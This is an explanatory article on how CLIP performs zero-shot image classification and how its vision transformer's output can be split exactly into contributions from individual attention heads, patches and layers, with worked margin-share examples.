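# Attributing CLIP's zero-shot classifications to individual attention heads

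## How a contrastive model classifies images without being trained on the classes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a contrastive vision-language model, a type of neural network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021 and explained how it works in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training brings the two vectors close together when the text belongs with the image. To classify an image, a user lists some class names and checks which name's vector is closest to the image's vector.

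In several versions of CLIP, the image encoder is a vision transformer, a network whose layers each contain a dozen or more parallel units called attention heads. Attributing a classification to individual heads means working out how much each head added to the winning class's score. This can help show, for instance, whether a bird classifier relies on the bird or the background.

Encoders of this type are widely used. *Clipstral* (2026), which presents a new open model from the French company Mistral, says they are used to search large image and video collections, classify their contents and remove near-duplicates. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds content moderation, autonomous perception and robotics. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) notes that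 many language models that accept images process them with CLIP or the later, related SigLIP. A few recent ones, such as Google's Gemma-4 12B, have no separate encoder.

### Two encoders and a shared space

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from public sources on the internet. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they looked for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. OpenAI never released the collection, so most replications use open web-scale datasets, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

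The team first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. The network learned slowly because the text people write alongside the same picture varies so much. A simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contains, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as fast. The team then replaced word prediction with a matching task, in which the model receives a batch of images and a batch of captions and must match each caption to its image. This improved efficiency by another factor of four.

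Suppose the batch holds $N$ pairs. The image encoder maps image $i$ to a vector $v_i$ and the text encoder maps caption $j$ to a vector $t_j$. Both vectors have the same number of entries, and the space they lie in is the shared space. The model compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle v_i, t_j \rangle}{\|v_i\| \, \|t_j\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. Dividing by the two lengths makes the similarity depend only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

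Training then minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_{ji}}} \right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$, among all images in the batch. The model learns the scale $\gamma$ along with its other parameters, and a larger $\gamma$ turns the same difference in similarity into a more confident choice. Lowering the loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs relative to the $N^2 - N$ false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each contained over a billion false pairs.

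The training is called "contrastive" because it only requires a photograph of a dog to lie nearer to its own caption than to the 32,767 others in the batch. Nobody specifies what the vector for a dog should look like. Over many batches, this comparison is enough to organise the space by meaning. Mistral has since trained Clipstral with the same loss.

### From class names to a prediction

Suppose someone wants to sort bird photographs into "landbird" and "waterbird" and has no labelled examples. With CLIP the procedure runs as follows.

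1. Put each class name into a template, a stock caption with a gap in it, which gives "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird".
2. Pass each caption through the text encoder. The resulting vector is the class embedding.
3. Pass the photograph through the image encoder to get the image representation.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the image representation and each class embedding. This number is the class score.
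5. Choose the class with the highest score.

Classification needs only the scores, but multiplying them by $\gamma$ and applying a softmax, as in the fractions above, converts them to probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order but shows how much a small difference in score can matter. Radford and colleagues capped $\gamma$ at 100. At that value, hypothetical scores of 0.28 for "landbird" and 0.24 for "waterbird" would give odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of "landbird". The difference between the two scores, here 0.04, is the margin, and its sign determines which of the two classes wins.

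Radford and colleagues point out that the procedure amounts to an ordinary linear classifier. A linear classifier has one set of weights per class and scores an image for each class by multiplying the image's features by that class's weights and adding the products. The weights normally come from training on labelled examples, but CLIP's text encoder produces them from the class names. Users can store these weights and apply them to any number of images. Each training batch was, in effect, a classification problem of the same form, with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

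The template matters because a bare class name can be ambiguous and because single words were rare as captions in the training data. ImageNet, for example, has separate "crane" classes for the machine and the bird, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a breed of dog. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5. The embeddings are averaged in the shared space, so each class still has a single embedding. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) follow the same practice in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*.

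This way of classifying is called "zero-shot". In computer vision, the term usually means recognising kinds of object that were absent from training, but Radford and colleagues use it more loosely, for performance on a dataset whose labelled examples the model was not trained on. CLIP's training data very probably included many captioned images of dogs, but not a set of images sorted into a list of classes that included "dog".

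A class name also specifies a concept more directly than a few example images do. A single picture of a dog on a sofa also shows the sofa, the room and the lighting, so the picture alone doesn't establish what its label refers to. On average over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a linear classifier trained on the same image features with four labelled examples per class.

### ImageNet accuracy as the yardstick

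The usual measure of such a classifier is its accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is correct, so random guessing would get about 0.1%. The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's own labelled images. Open models have improved since. In *Clipstral*'s comparison, Meta's PE-Core-G reaches 85.2%, Google's SigLIP2-g 84.0% and Clipstral itself 82.3%, each with the best of several image sizes and resizing methods.

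ImageNet accuracy is convenient for studying a model's parts because researchers can alter a part and measure how far accuracy drops. But it is an average over everyday objects, so a high score can hide poor performance on other tasks. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, counting objects and detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes. It classified 88.4% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92.5% for a simple logistic regression on raw pixels.

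### Inside the vision transformer

The image encoder's design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, a network developed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. CLIP's version differs only in small details. The most important model for research on heads is ViT-L-14, where L stands for "Large" and 14 is the width and height of each patch in pixels.

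The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches in a 16 by 16 grid. A linear map turns the 588 colour values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token because the token would otherwise carry no information about where its patch was in the image. It also puts a class token in front of the others, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. By the last layer, the class token summarises the image, and the model computes the image representation from it.

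The 257 tokens then pass through 24 layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither replaces the tokens. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. With $Z^{l}$ for all the tokens after layer $l$, the two steps are:

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l})) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

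MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the attention layer, and LN stands for layer normalisation. The residual stream is the running vector of a token, to which every block adds its output.

The attention layer moves information between tokens using several heads, 16 of them in ViT-L-14. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a vector with 64 entries. To update the class token, a head takes the inner product of the class token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of 64, and applies a softmax to get attention weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of all the tokens' values, and a final matrix converts the result back to 1,024 numbers. The weights therefore determine where in the image the head collects the information contained in the values. All 16 heads do this at once with different learned matrices, so one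 may draw on the whole image while another draws on a few patches.

The MLP works on each token separately, applying a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function, then a second linear map.

The class token starts out identical for every image, and MLPs cannot move information between tokens, so any information about a particular image in the final class token must have reached it through attention heads. This makes the heads a natural unit to examine, although earlier layers may have transformed the information in the patch tokens before a head moved it, and MLPs can transform it further afterwards.

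Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. For each token it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It comes before every attention layer and every MLP, and once more at the end. After that last normalisation, a matrix $P$ projects the class token into the shared space:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P \, \mathrm{LN}\big([Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

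$I$ is the image, $L$ is the number of layers and $[Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}$ is the final state of the class token. The projection maps 1,024 numbers to 768 in ViT-L-14, and 768 to 512 in the smaller ViT-B models. The text encoder is also a transformer and ends in a similar way, by normalising and projecting its last token.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP trained on the public dataset LAION-2B. The last column shows the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy they measured for each size.

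| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Width of residual stream | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 | 70.22% |
| ViT-L-14 | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 75.25% |
| ViT-H-14 | 32 | 16 | 512 | 1,280 | 77.95% |

Some contrastive models have a different design. Five of the eight original CLIP models use convolutional networks as image encoders. Clipstral has no class token at the end and instead takes the largest value of each entry across all the patch tokens.

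### Which heads produced the answer

Suppose CLIP classifies a photograph of a duck in front of a forest as "landbird". The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures like this, made by placing photographed birds on backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to misclassify those where the background doesn't match the bird's usual habitat. Attributing the duck's misclassification to individual heads means finding which of the 384 heads in ViT-L-14 raised the score of "landbird" above that of "waterbird", and by how much.

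Most older methods of explaining image classifiers instead produce a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output. For the duck, a heatmap might usefully highlight the trees. But Gandelsman and colleagues point out that heatmaps cannot show the effect of attributes that aren't tied to a particular place in the image, such as an object's size or shape. If a heatmap highlights the duck itself, we still don't know whether the duck's colour, its outline or something else mattered.

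A heatmap also describes only one image, whereas a head is a fixed part of the model that processes every image. If a few heads account for most of the increase in the "landbird" score when trees are visible, one can change those heads once and measure the effect on every image. The same applies to a model in which an attacker has planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger pattern), if identifiable heads produce that response.

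The question is tractable because the final class token in the residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added to it. Each head also has an indirect effect that is harder to trace, because later layers take its output as part of their input. A head that adds little to the "landbird" score directly may still change what a dozen later heads add.

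## Splitting the image representation into contributions from layers and heads

The layers only add to the class token, so its final state is the starting token plus every vector they added. Gandelsman and colleagues used this property to split CLIP's image representation into contributions from layers, heads and image patches. They built on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021), which had split up small language models in the same way.

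### Unrolling the layers

After the first layer, the class token is its starting vector plus one attention update and one MLP update. The second layer adds two more updates. Continuing to the last layer, $L$, gives:

$$[Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}} = [Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1}))\big]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l}))\big]_{\text{cls}}$$

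In ViT-L-14, this is a sum of 49 vectors of 1,024 entries each: the starting token, 24 attention updates and 24 MLP updates. Only the starting token is the same for every image.

The formula only rearranges what the network already computes, so it involves no approximation. Attention layers and MLPs contain nonlinear steps, but these occur inside a block, before the block adds its output to the stream. The layer normalisation at each block's input also occurs before this addition. It changes what the block computes, but the formula takes the block's output as given.

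For the same reason, the formula doesn't explain why a term has a particular value. The update from layer 20 depends on the outputs of the 19 layers before it, but the formula attributes the whole update to layer 20. The split therefore covers only direct effects.

The matrix $P$ then projects the class token into the shared space. If we leave out the last layer normalisation for now, linearity lets us project each term separately and add up the results:

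$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1}))\big]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l}))\big]_{\text{cls}}$$

Each term is now a vector of 768 numbers in the same space as the class embeddings, so we can compare a single layer's update with the embedding of "a photo of a landbird" much as we would compare a whole image's embedding.

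### From layers to heads and patches

An attention layer's update is itself a sum over heads, although the usual description of attention hides this. In that description, each of the 16 heads produces a result vector of 64 numbers, the layer stacks the 16 results into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and an output matrix $W_O$ multiplies the stack. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_O$ into 16 blocks, one for each head's section of the stack:

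$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{16} \end{bmatrix} = \big[\, W_O^{1} \;\cdots\; W_O^{16} \,\big] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{16} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{16} W_O^{h} \, r^{h}$$

Stacking the heads' outputs and doing one large multiplication is faster, but the result is the same as if each head ran alone and added its own vector to the residual stream.

A head's result $r^h$ is in turn a weighted average over tokens. For the token at position $i$, the head multiplies the normalised token state by its value matrix $W_V^h$, which gives 64 numbers, and weights them by the attention $\alpha_i$ that the class token pays to that token. Combining the two matrices into one value-output matrix, $W_{VO}^{h} = W_O^{h} W_V^{h}$, gives the vector that head $h$ of layer $l$ moves from token $i$ to the class token:

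$$x_i^{l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h} \, W_{VO}^{l,h} \, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state of token $i$ when it reaches the layer. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) compare the attention weights to a router. The value-output matrix determines which information the head moves, such as the redness of an apple. Unlike the attention weights, this matrix is the same for every image.

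Projecting each of these vectors gives the smallest pieces of the decomposition:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P \, x_i^{l,h}$$

ViT-L-14 has 257 tokens and 384 heads, so one image yields 98,688 pieces. One can picture them as a large table with a row for each token and a column for each head, where every cell holds a vector of 768 numbers. Adding up a column gives the head contribution, and adding up a row gives the patch contribution:

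$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{patch}}^{i} = \sum_{l,\,h} c_{i,l,h}$$

The first sum runs over all 257 tokens, including the class token, and the second over every head in every layer. The full image representation is the sum of 409 terms, made up of 384 head contributions, 24 MLP terms and the starting token. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses the same formula to audit all the heads in this model.

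For the duck in front of a forest, the head contributions show which heads pushed the image representation toward "landbird", and the patch contributions show which parts of the picture that push came from. A single cell gives the contribution of one head from one patch. In one of Gandelsman and colleagues' examples, most of the contribution of head 13 in layer 22 toward "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

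To test the patch contributions, the same team compared each one with the text for the image's class and marked patches that scored above a threshold as part of the object. This labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with annotated objects. The best of six earlier heatmap methods labelled 70.3% correctly.

Patch contributions refer to tokens at the input of a head, not to pieces of the original picture. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out this distinction in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. By layer 22, the token that started as a patch of the duck's wing has been through 21 attention layers, any of which may have added information about the trees. The patch contribution shows which token passed information to the class token, but that information may have originated in another part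 of the picture. The segmentation result suggests that information usually stays close to where it originated, at least for the main object in an ImageNet photograph.

### Treating the last layer normalisation exactly

The last layer normalisation comes between the sum and the projection, and it isn't linear. For a class token $x$ it computes:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b$$

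Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, computed with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $g$ and $b$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms together, normalising each term separately and adding the results would give the wrong answer.

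Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that actually occur, and then treat them as fixed numbers. Write $x = \sum_k x_k$ for the sum of all the terms. The image representation becomes:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_k \tilde{P} x_k + P\Big(b - \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\, g\Big), \qquad \tilde{P} = \frac{1}{\sigma} P \, \mathrm{diag}(g)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ is the matrix with the entries of $g$ on its diagonal. The scale has moved into the projection, so $\tilde{P}$ takes the place of $P$ in the formulas above and differs slightly from image to image. What remains is an offset that belongs to no particular term. Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$, so that in ViT-L-14 each head receives 1/384 of it and each token 1/257. With this correction the terms add up exactly to the image representation that the model computed.

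Fixing $\sigma$ this way is common in research on transformers. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a model that plays the board game Othello, does so for the same purpose and notes that fixing $\sigma$ leaves the computed result unchanged.

### The equal split is a convention

Nothing in the model requires the offset to be divided equally, and other researchers divide it differently. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) spreads it over every direct-effect term, including the MLPs and the starting token, rather than only the attention terms.

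The part of the offset that comes from the mean can be divided among the terms. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so if $\mu_k$ is the mean of the entries of $x_k$, then $\mu = \sum_k \mu_k$. Subtracting from each term its own mean leaves only the learned shift $b$ to be divided among the terms or listed separately. Geometrically, subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along $\mathbf{1}$, which is the same linear operation for every input. Gentile and colleagues build this operation into the weights by adjusting each head's output matrix so that the entries of the head's output always sum to zero.

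The choice can matter a lot. For example, suppose $g$ is all ones, $b$ is zero, and only two heads, A and B, have written to a residual stream with four entries. Their outputs sum to a vector with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

| | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the stream | (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 5, 1) |
| After normalisation, offset split equally | (1.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) | (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
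| After normalisation, each head's own mean subtracted | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

Head B added the same number to every entry. Normalisation removes any such constant, so deleting B would not change the output. Subtracting each head's own mean correctly gives B a contribution of zero, but the equal split gives it a small negative contribution.

In CLIP, the two methods assign a term $k$ vectors that differ by

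$$\Big(\mu_k - \frac{\mu}{K}\Big) \frac{1}{\sigma} P g$$

where $K$ is the number of terms that share the offset and $b$ is split equally in both cases. The disagreement always lies along the single direction $Pg$, and it is small for heads whose mean is close to the average. It cancels out over the whole sum. Still, a head's contribution is only fully defined once the convention is known, and two studies that use different conventions can report different numbers for the same head and image.

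It is similarly unclear how to assign an attention layer's output bias to individual heads, because the layer adds it once rather than once per head. Balasubramanian and colleagues again divide the bias equally among the terms. The bias is the same for every image, so it cancels out when we compare a head's contributions to different images.

### Why the sum is exact but the scale can move

The decomposition is exact for the image and forward pass that produced it. It does not exactly predict the effect of changing a head's output, because that change would also alter $\sigma$ and therefore the size of every other term.

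Suppose the class token is the sum of two orthogonal terms, each with a mean of zero, whose entries have standard deviations of 4 and 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, so normalisation divides both terms by 5 and leaves the second with a standard deviation of 0.6. If we delete the first term and normalise again, the divisor falls to 3 and the second term's standard deviation rises to 1, even though the output of the head that produced it is unchanged. A decomposition with the divisor fixed at 5 would incorrectly leave it at 0.6.

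Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For each attention head, they calculated the fixed-scale contribution to the score of the correct next token. They also subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and measured how much the score actually changed. The average gap between the two values was 49% of the average size of the actual change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap was zero in a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without any layer normalisation.

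The error can be this large even though a single head supplies only a small part of the stream, because a small change in $\sigma$ rescales the rest of the sum, which is large compared with one head's contribution.

The 49% doesn't apply directly to CLIP's predictions, because CLIP picks the class with the highest score, and multiplying the whole image representation by a positive number doesn't change the order of the classes. If $b$ were zero, changing $\sigma$ would only rescale the representation in this way, so it could never change the predicted class. When $b$ is nonzero, changing $\sigma$ also changes the size of the fixed shift relative to the rest of the sum, which can change the predicted class when the top scores are close. Individual scores and margins are more sensitive to the scale than the predicted class is.

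This error concerns only the last normalisation. Changing a head during the forward pass also changes the input to later layers, and so the vectors they output. No treatment of the final sum can capture this indirect effect.

### ResNet versions of CLIP

The decomposition requires that layers only add to the residual stream. The ResNet versions of CLIP, which are convolutional networks, also have residual connections, but after each addition they apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs, so the contributions of earlier layers cannot be separated.

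In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) therefore start their analysis at the end of the network. For CLIP, OpenAI replaced the average pooling at the end of a standard ResNet with attention pooling, a single attention layer that turns a grid of image features into one vector. This layer receives the output of the last convolutional block as one token per grid position. The average of these tokens serves as the class token, and the layer's output at the class token is the image representation. This representation is again a sum over heads and tokens.

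Bu and Gandelsman go one step further and split each token into its individual entries, which they call neurons. Let $z_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and let $w^{n,h}$ be the part of head $h$'s value-output matrix that multiplies this neuron. The contribution of the neuron through that head is:

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big( \sum_{i=0}^{K} \alpha_i^{h} \, z_{i,n} \Big) \, w^{n,h}$$

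$K$ is now the number of grid positions. The bracket is a single number that varies with the image, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector in the shared space, so the contribution of a neuron-head pair is always a multiple of $w^{n,h}$. A neuron's total contribution has no fixed direction, because the neuron acts through all the heads, in proportions that depend on where each head attends.

Bu and Gandelsman's experiments support the algebra. When they replaced each pair's contribution with its position along one direction, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. A small share of the pairs carries most of the information. When they left a fixed 20% of the pairs intact and held the rest at their average values, accuracy fell by only about 5%.

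The neuron-head pairs are often more specific than the neurons alone. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to butterflies, and its pairing with one head responds to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things, and the method covers only the last convolutional block and the pooling layer. The method outlines objects better than earlier methods for this kind of network. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with a label for each region, its mean overlap with the annotated regions was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP on the same network. The best comparable method for vision transformers reached 40.1%.

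### Vision transformers outside CLIP

Many other vision transformers have a residual stream that allows this kind of split, but the details of the sum differ. Swin, for example, computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. Some other models average all the final tokens instead of using a class token. Deriving a new formula by hand for each design would be slow and easy to get wrong.

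Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the derivation with an algorithm called RepDecompose. It starts at the final representation and works backwards through the graph of operations that standard software records while a model runs. At each linear operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, it applies that operation to each term separately. It stops at nonlinear operations and at the inputs of attention layers and MLPs, so it returns only direct contributions. The team used it on DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, but did not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks.

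This gives each head a vector, but the vector lies in the model's own representation space. None of these models has a text encoder, so there is no caption to compare the vector with. The team's second algorithm, CompAlign, translates the contributions into CLIP's space. It trains a separate linear map $f_k$ for each component, so that the translated contributions $f_k(c_k)$ add up to a vector pointing in the same direction as CLIP's representation of the same image, $z_{\text{CLIP}}$:

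$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ 1 - \cos\Big( \sum_k f_k(c_k), \, z_{\text{CLIP}} \Big) \Big] + \lambda \sum_k \big\| f_k^{\top} f_k - \mathbf{I} \big\|_F$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, which need no labels. The second part is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection ($\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures the size of a matrix). Without the penalty, a map could shrink some directions and stretch others, so a head whose output varies a lot with shape and only a little with texture could look like a texture head in CLIP's space. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the maps always preserve which of two vectors is longer, both within a component and between components, only if every map is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant that all the maps share.

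They checked the result on a DeiT model trained to classify ImageNet. That model has its own vector for each ImageNet class, so they could find the ten classes that best describe each component without using CLIP. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space and picked ten classes again, this time using CLIP's text embeddings.

| Method | Exact matches among the ten classes | Cosine distance from CLIP's image vector |
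|---|---|---|
| One shared map for all components | 8% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 18.5% | 0.17 |

CompAlign did best, but on average fewer than two of the ten classes agreed. Exact matching is a strict test because there are 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and a near miss counts as a failure. Even so, verbal descriptions of heads are less certain for DeiT and Swin than for CLIP. The split into contributions is just as exact, but the descriptions also depend on a learned translation, and CLIP provides a target only for the sum of the translated vectors.

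## From a head's contribution to its share of a class score

A head contribution in ViT-L-14 is a vector of 768 numbers, but a prediction depends on only one number per class. The inner product of the contribution with a class embedding gives the head's part of that class's score. To see why the model scored one class higher than another, we take the inner product of the contribution with the difference between the two class embeddings.

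### The raw head score

Write $v$ for the image representation, $c_k$ for the terms that add up to it, and $u_y$ for the embedding of class $y$, rescaled to length 1. The inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the class score splits in the same way as the image representation:

$$s_y = \frac{\langle v, u_y \rangle}{\|v\|} = \frac{1}{\|v\|} \sum_k \langle c_k, u_y \rangle$$

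The raw head score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is this head's term in the sum, before the division:

$$r_y^{l,h} = \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}, u_y \rangle$$

The model's class score is exactly the sum of the raw scores of all the heads, the MLP terms and the starting token, divided by the length of the image vector. The divisor is the same for every term, so it doesn't affect how heads compare on a single image.

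Gandelsman and colleagues use this inner product to search for images. They choose a head and a description, such as "A semicircular arch", and find the images for which the inner product is largest. In most of their examples, the images matched the description. *TraceCLIP* (2026) similarly compares patch contributions with text embeddings to describe parts of an image.

Unlike this kind of image search, which compares different images with the same text, classification compares the same image with a different text for each class. The raw score can mislead in classification because a head can raise the scores of all the classes without favouring any of them.

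### The margin share

The margin share of a head is the part of the margin between class $y$ and a rival class $y'$ that comes from this head:

$$m_{y,y'}^{l,h} = \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}, \, u_y - u_{y'} \rangle = r_y^{l,h} - r_{y'}^{l,h}$$

A positive share pushes the model toward $y$ and a negative share pushes it toward $y'$. As with raw scores, the shares of all the terms add up to the model's margin once we divide by the length of the image vector:

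$$s_y - s_{y'} = \frac{1}{\|v\|} \sum_k \langle c_k, \, u_y - u_{y'} \rangle$$

The class embeddings must be rescaled to length 1 before the subtraction. Otherwise, the class with the longer embedding would get an advantage that cosine similarity removes.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose the embeddings of "waterbird" and "landbird" are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The image is the duck in front of a forest. Head A contributes (3, 1), head B contributes (1, 5), and everything else in the model contributes (4, 3).

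| Term | Contribution | Raw waterbird score | Raw landbird score | Margin share, waterbird over landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Head B | (1, 5) | 3.8 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Everything else | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Sum | (8, 9) | 11.8 | 12.0 | −0.2 |

For head B, the raw waterbird score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. The difference between the two class embeddings is (0.2, −0.2), so B's margin share is 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.8.

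The image vector (8, 9) has a length of about 12.04. Dividing by this length gives class scores of 0.980 for "waterbird" and 0.997 for "landbird", a margin of −0.017, so the model predicts "landbird". With the scale $\gamma$ at 100, the odds in favor of "landbird" are about 5 to 1.

Head B has a higher raw waterbird score than head A, yet it pushes against "waterbird". It causes the mistake, because the other shares add up to +0.6. Its raw score is high because its contribution is large and the two class embeddings point in similar directions. The waterbird embedding is (0.7, 0.7) + (0.1, −0.1), and the landbird embedding is (0.7, 0.7) − (0.1, −0.1). The common part gives head B 4.2 points toward both classes, while the part that differs subtracts 0.4 from its "waterbird" score and adds 0.4 to its "landbird" score. Head A gets only 2.8 points from the common part, but the part that differs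 adds 0.2 to its "waterbird" score. Subtracting one class embedding from the other removes the common part.

A margin share is an amount, not a percentage, and it can be larger than the total margin. Head B's share is four times the total, and this multiple has no upper limit because the other terms can cancel almost all of B's share. Percentages of the margin are therefore most misleading for close decisions. A better unit is the change in log-odds, which we get by multiplying each share by $\gamma / \|v\|$. In the example, A adds 3.3 to the log-odds of "waterbird" over "landbird", B subtracts 6.6 and the other terms add 1.7.

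The same subtraction works for image patches. Gandelsman and colleagues made a heatmap for each of two descriptions and subtracted one from the other. The result showed which areas made the image more similar to one description than to the other, and these areas corresponded to things mentioned in only one of the descriptions.

### Comparing a head with its own average

A head may write nearly the same vector for every image. If that vector lies closer to "landbird" than to "waterbird", the head has a negative margin share on a picture of a gull at sea. The share is part of the sum, but it doesn't show that the head responded to anything in the picture.

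To separate the two, we can subtract the head's average contribution over a set of images, $\bar{c}_{\text{head}}^{l,h}$, before taking the inner product:

$$\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} - \bar{c}_{\text{head}}^{l,h}, \, u_y - u_{y'} \rangle$$

The baseline is the average contribution. Suppose that, over a large set of bird photographs, this average is (1, 1) for head A, (1, 6) for head B, and (4, 3) for the rest of the model.

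| Term | Margin share on the duck | Share of the average contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Head B | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Sum | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

Head B now has a positive value because it pushes the model toward "landbird" on a typical image and only slightly less on this one. The duck moved the model toward "waterbird", but not enough to overcome the model's usual bias toward "landbird", most of which comes from head B.

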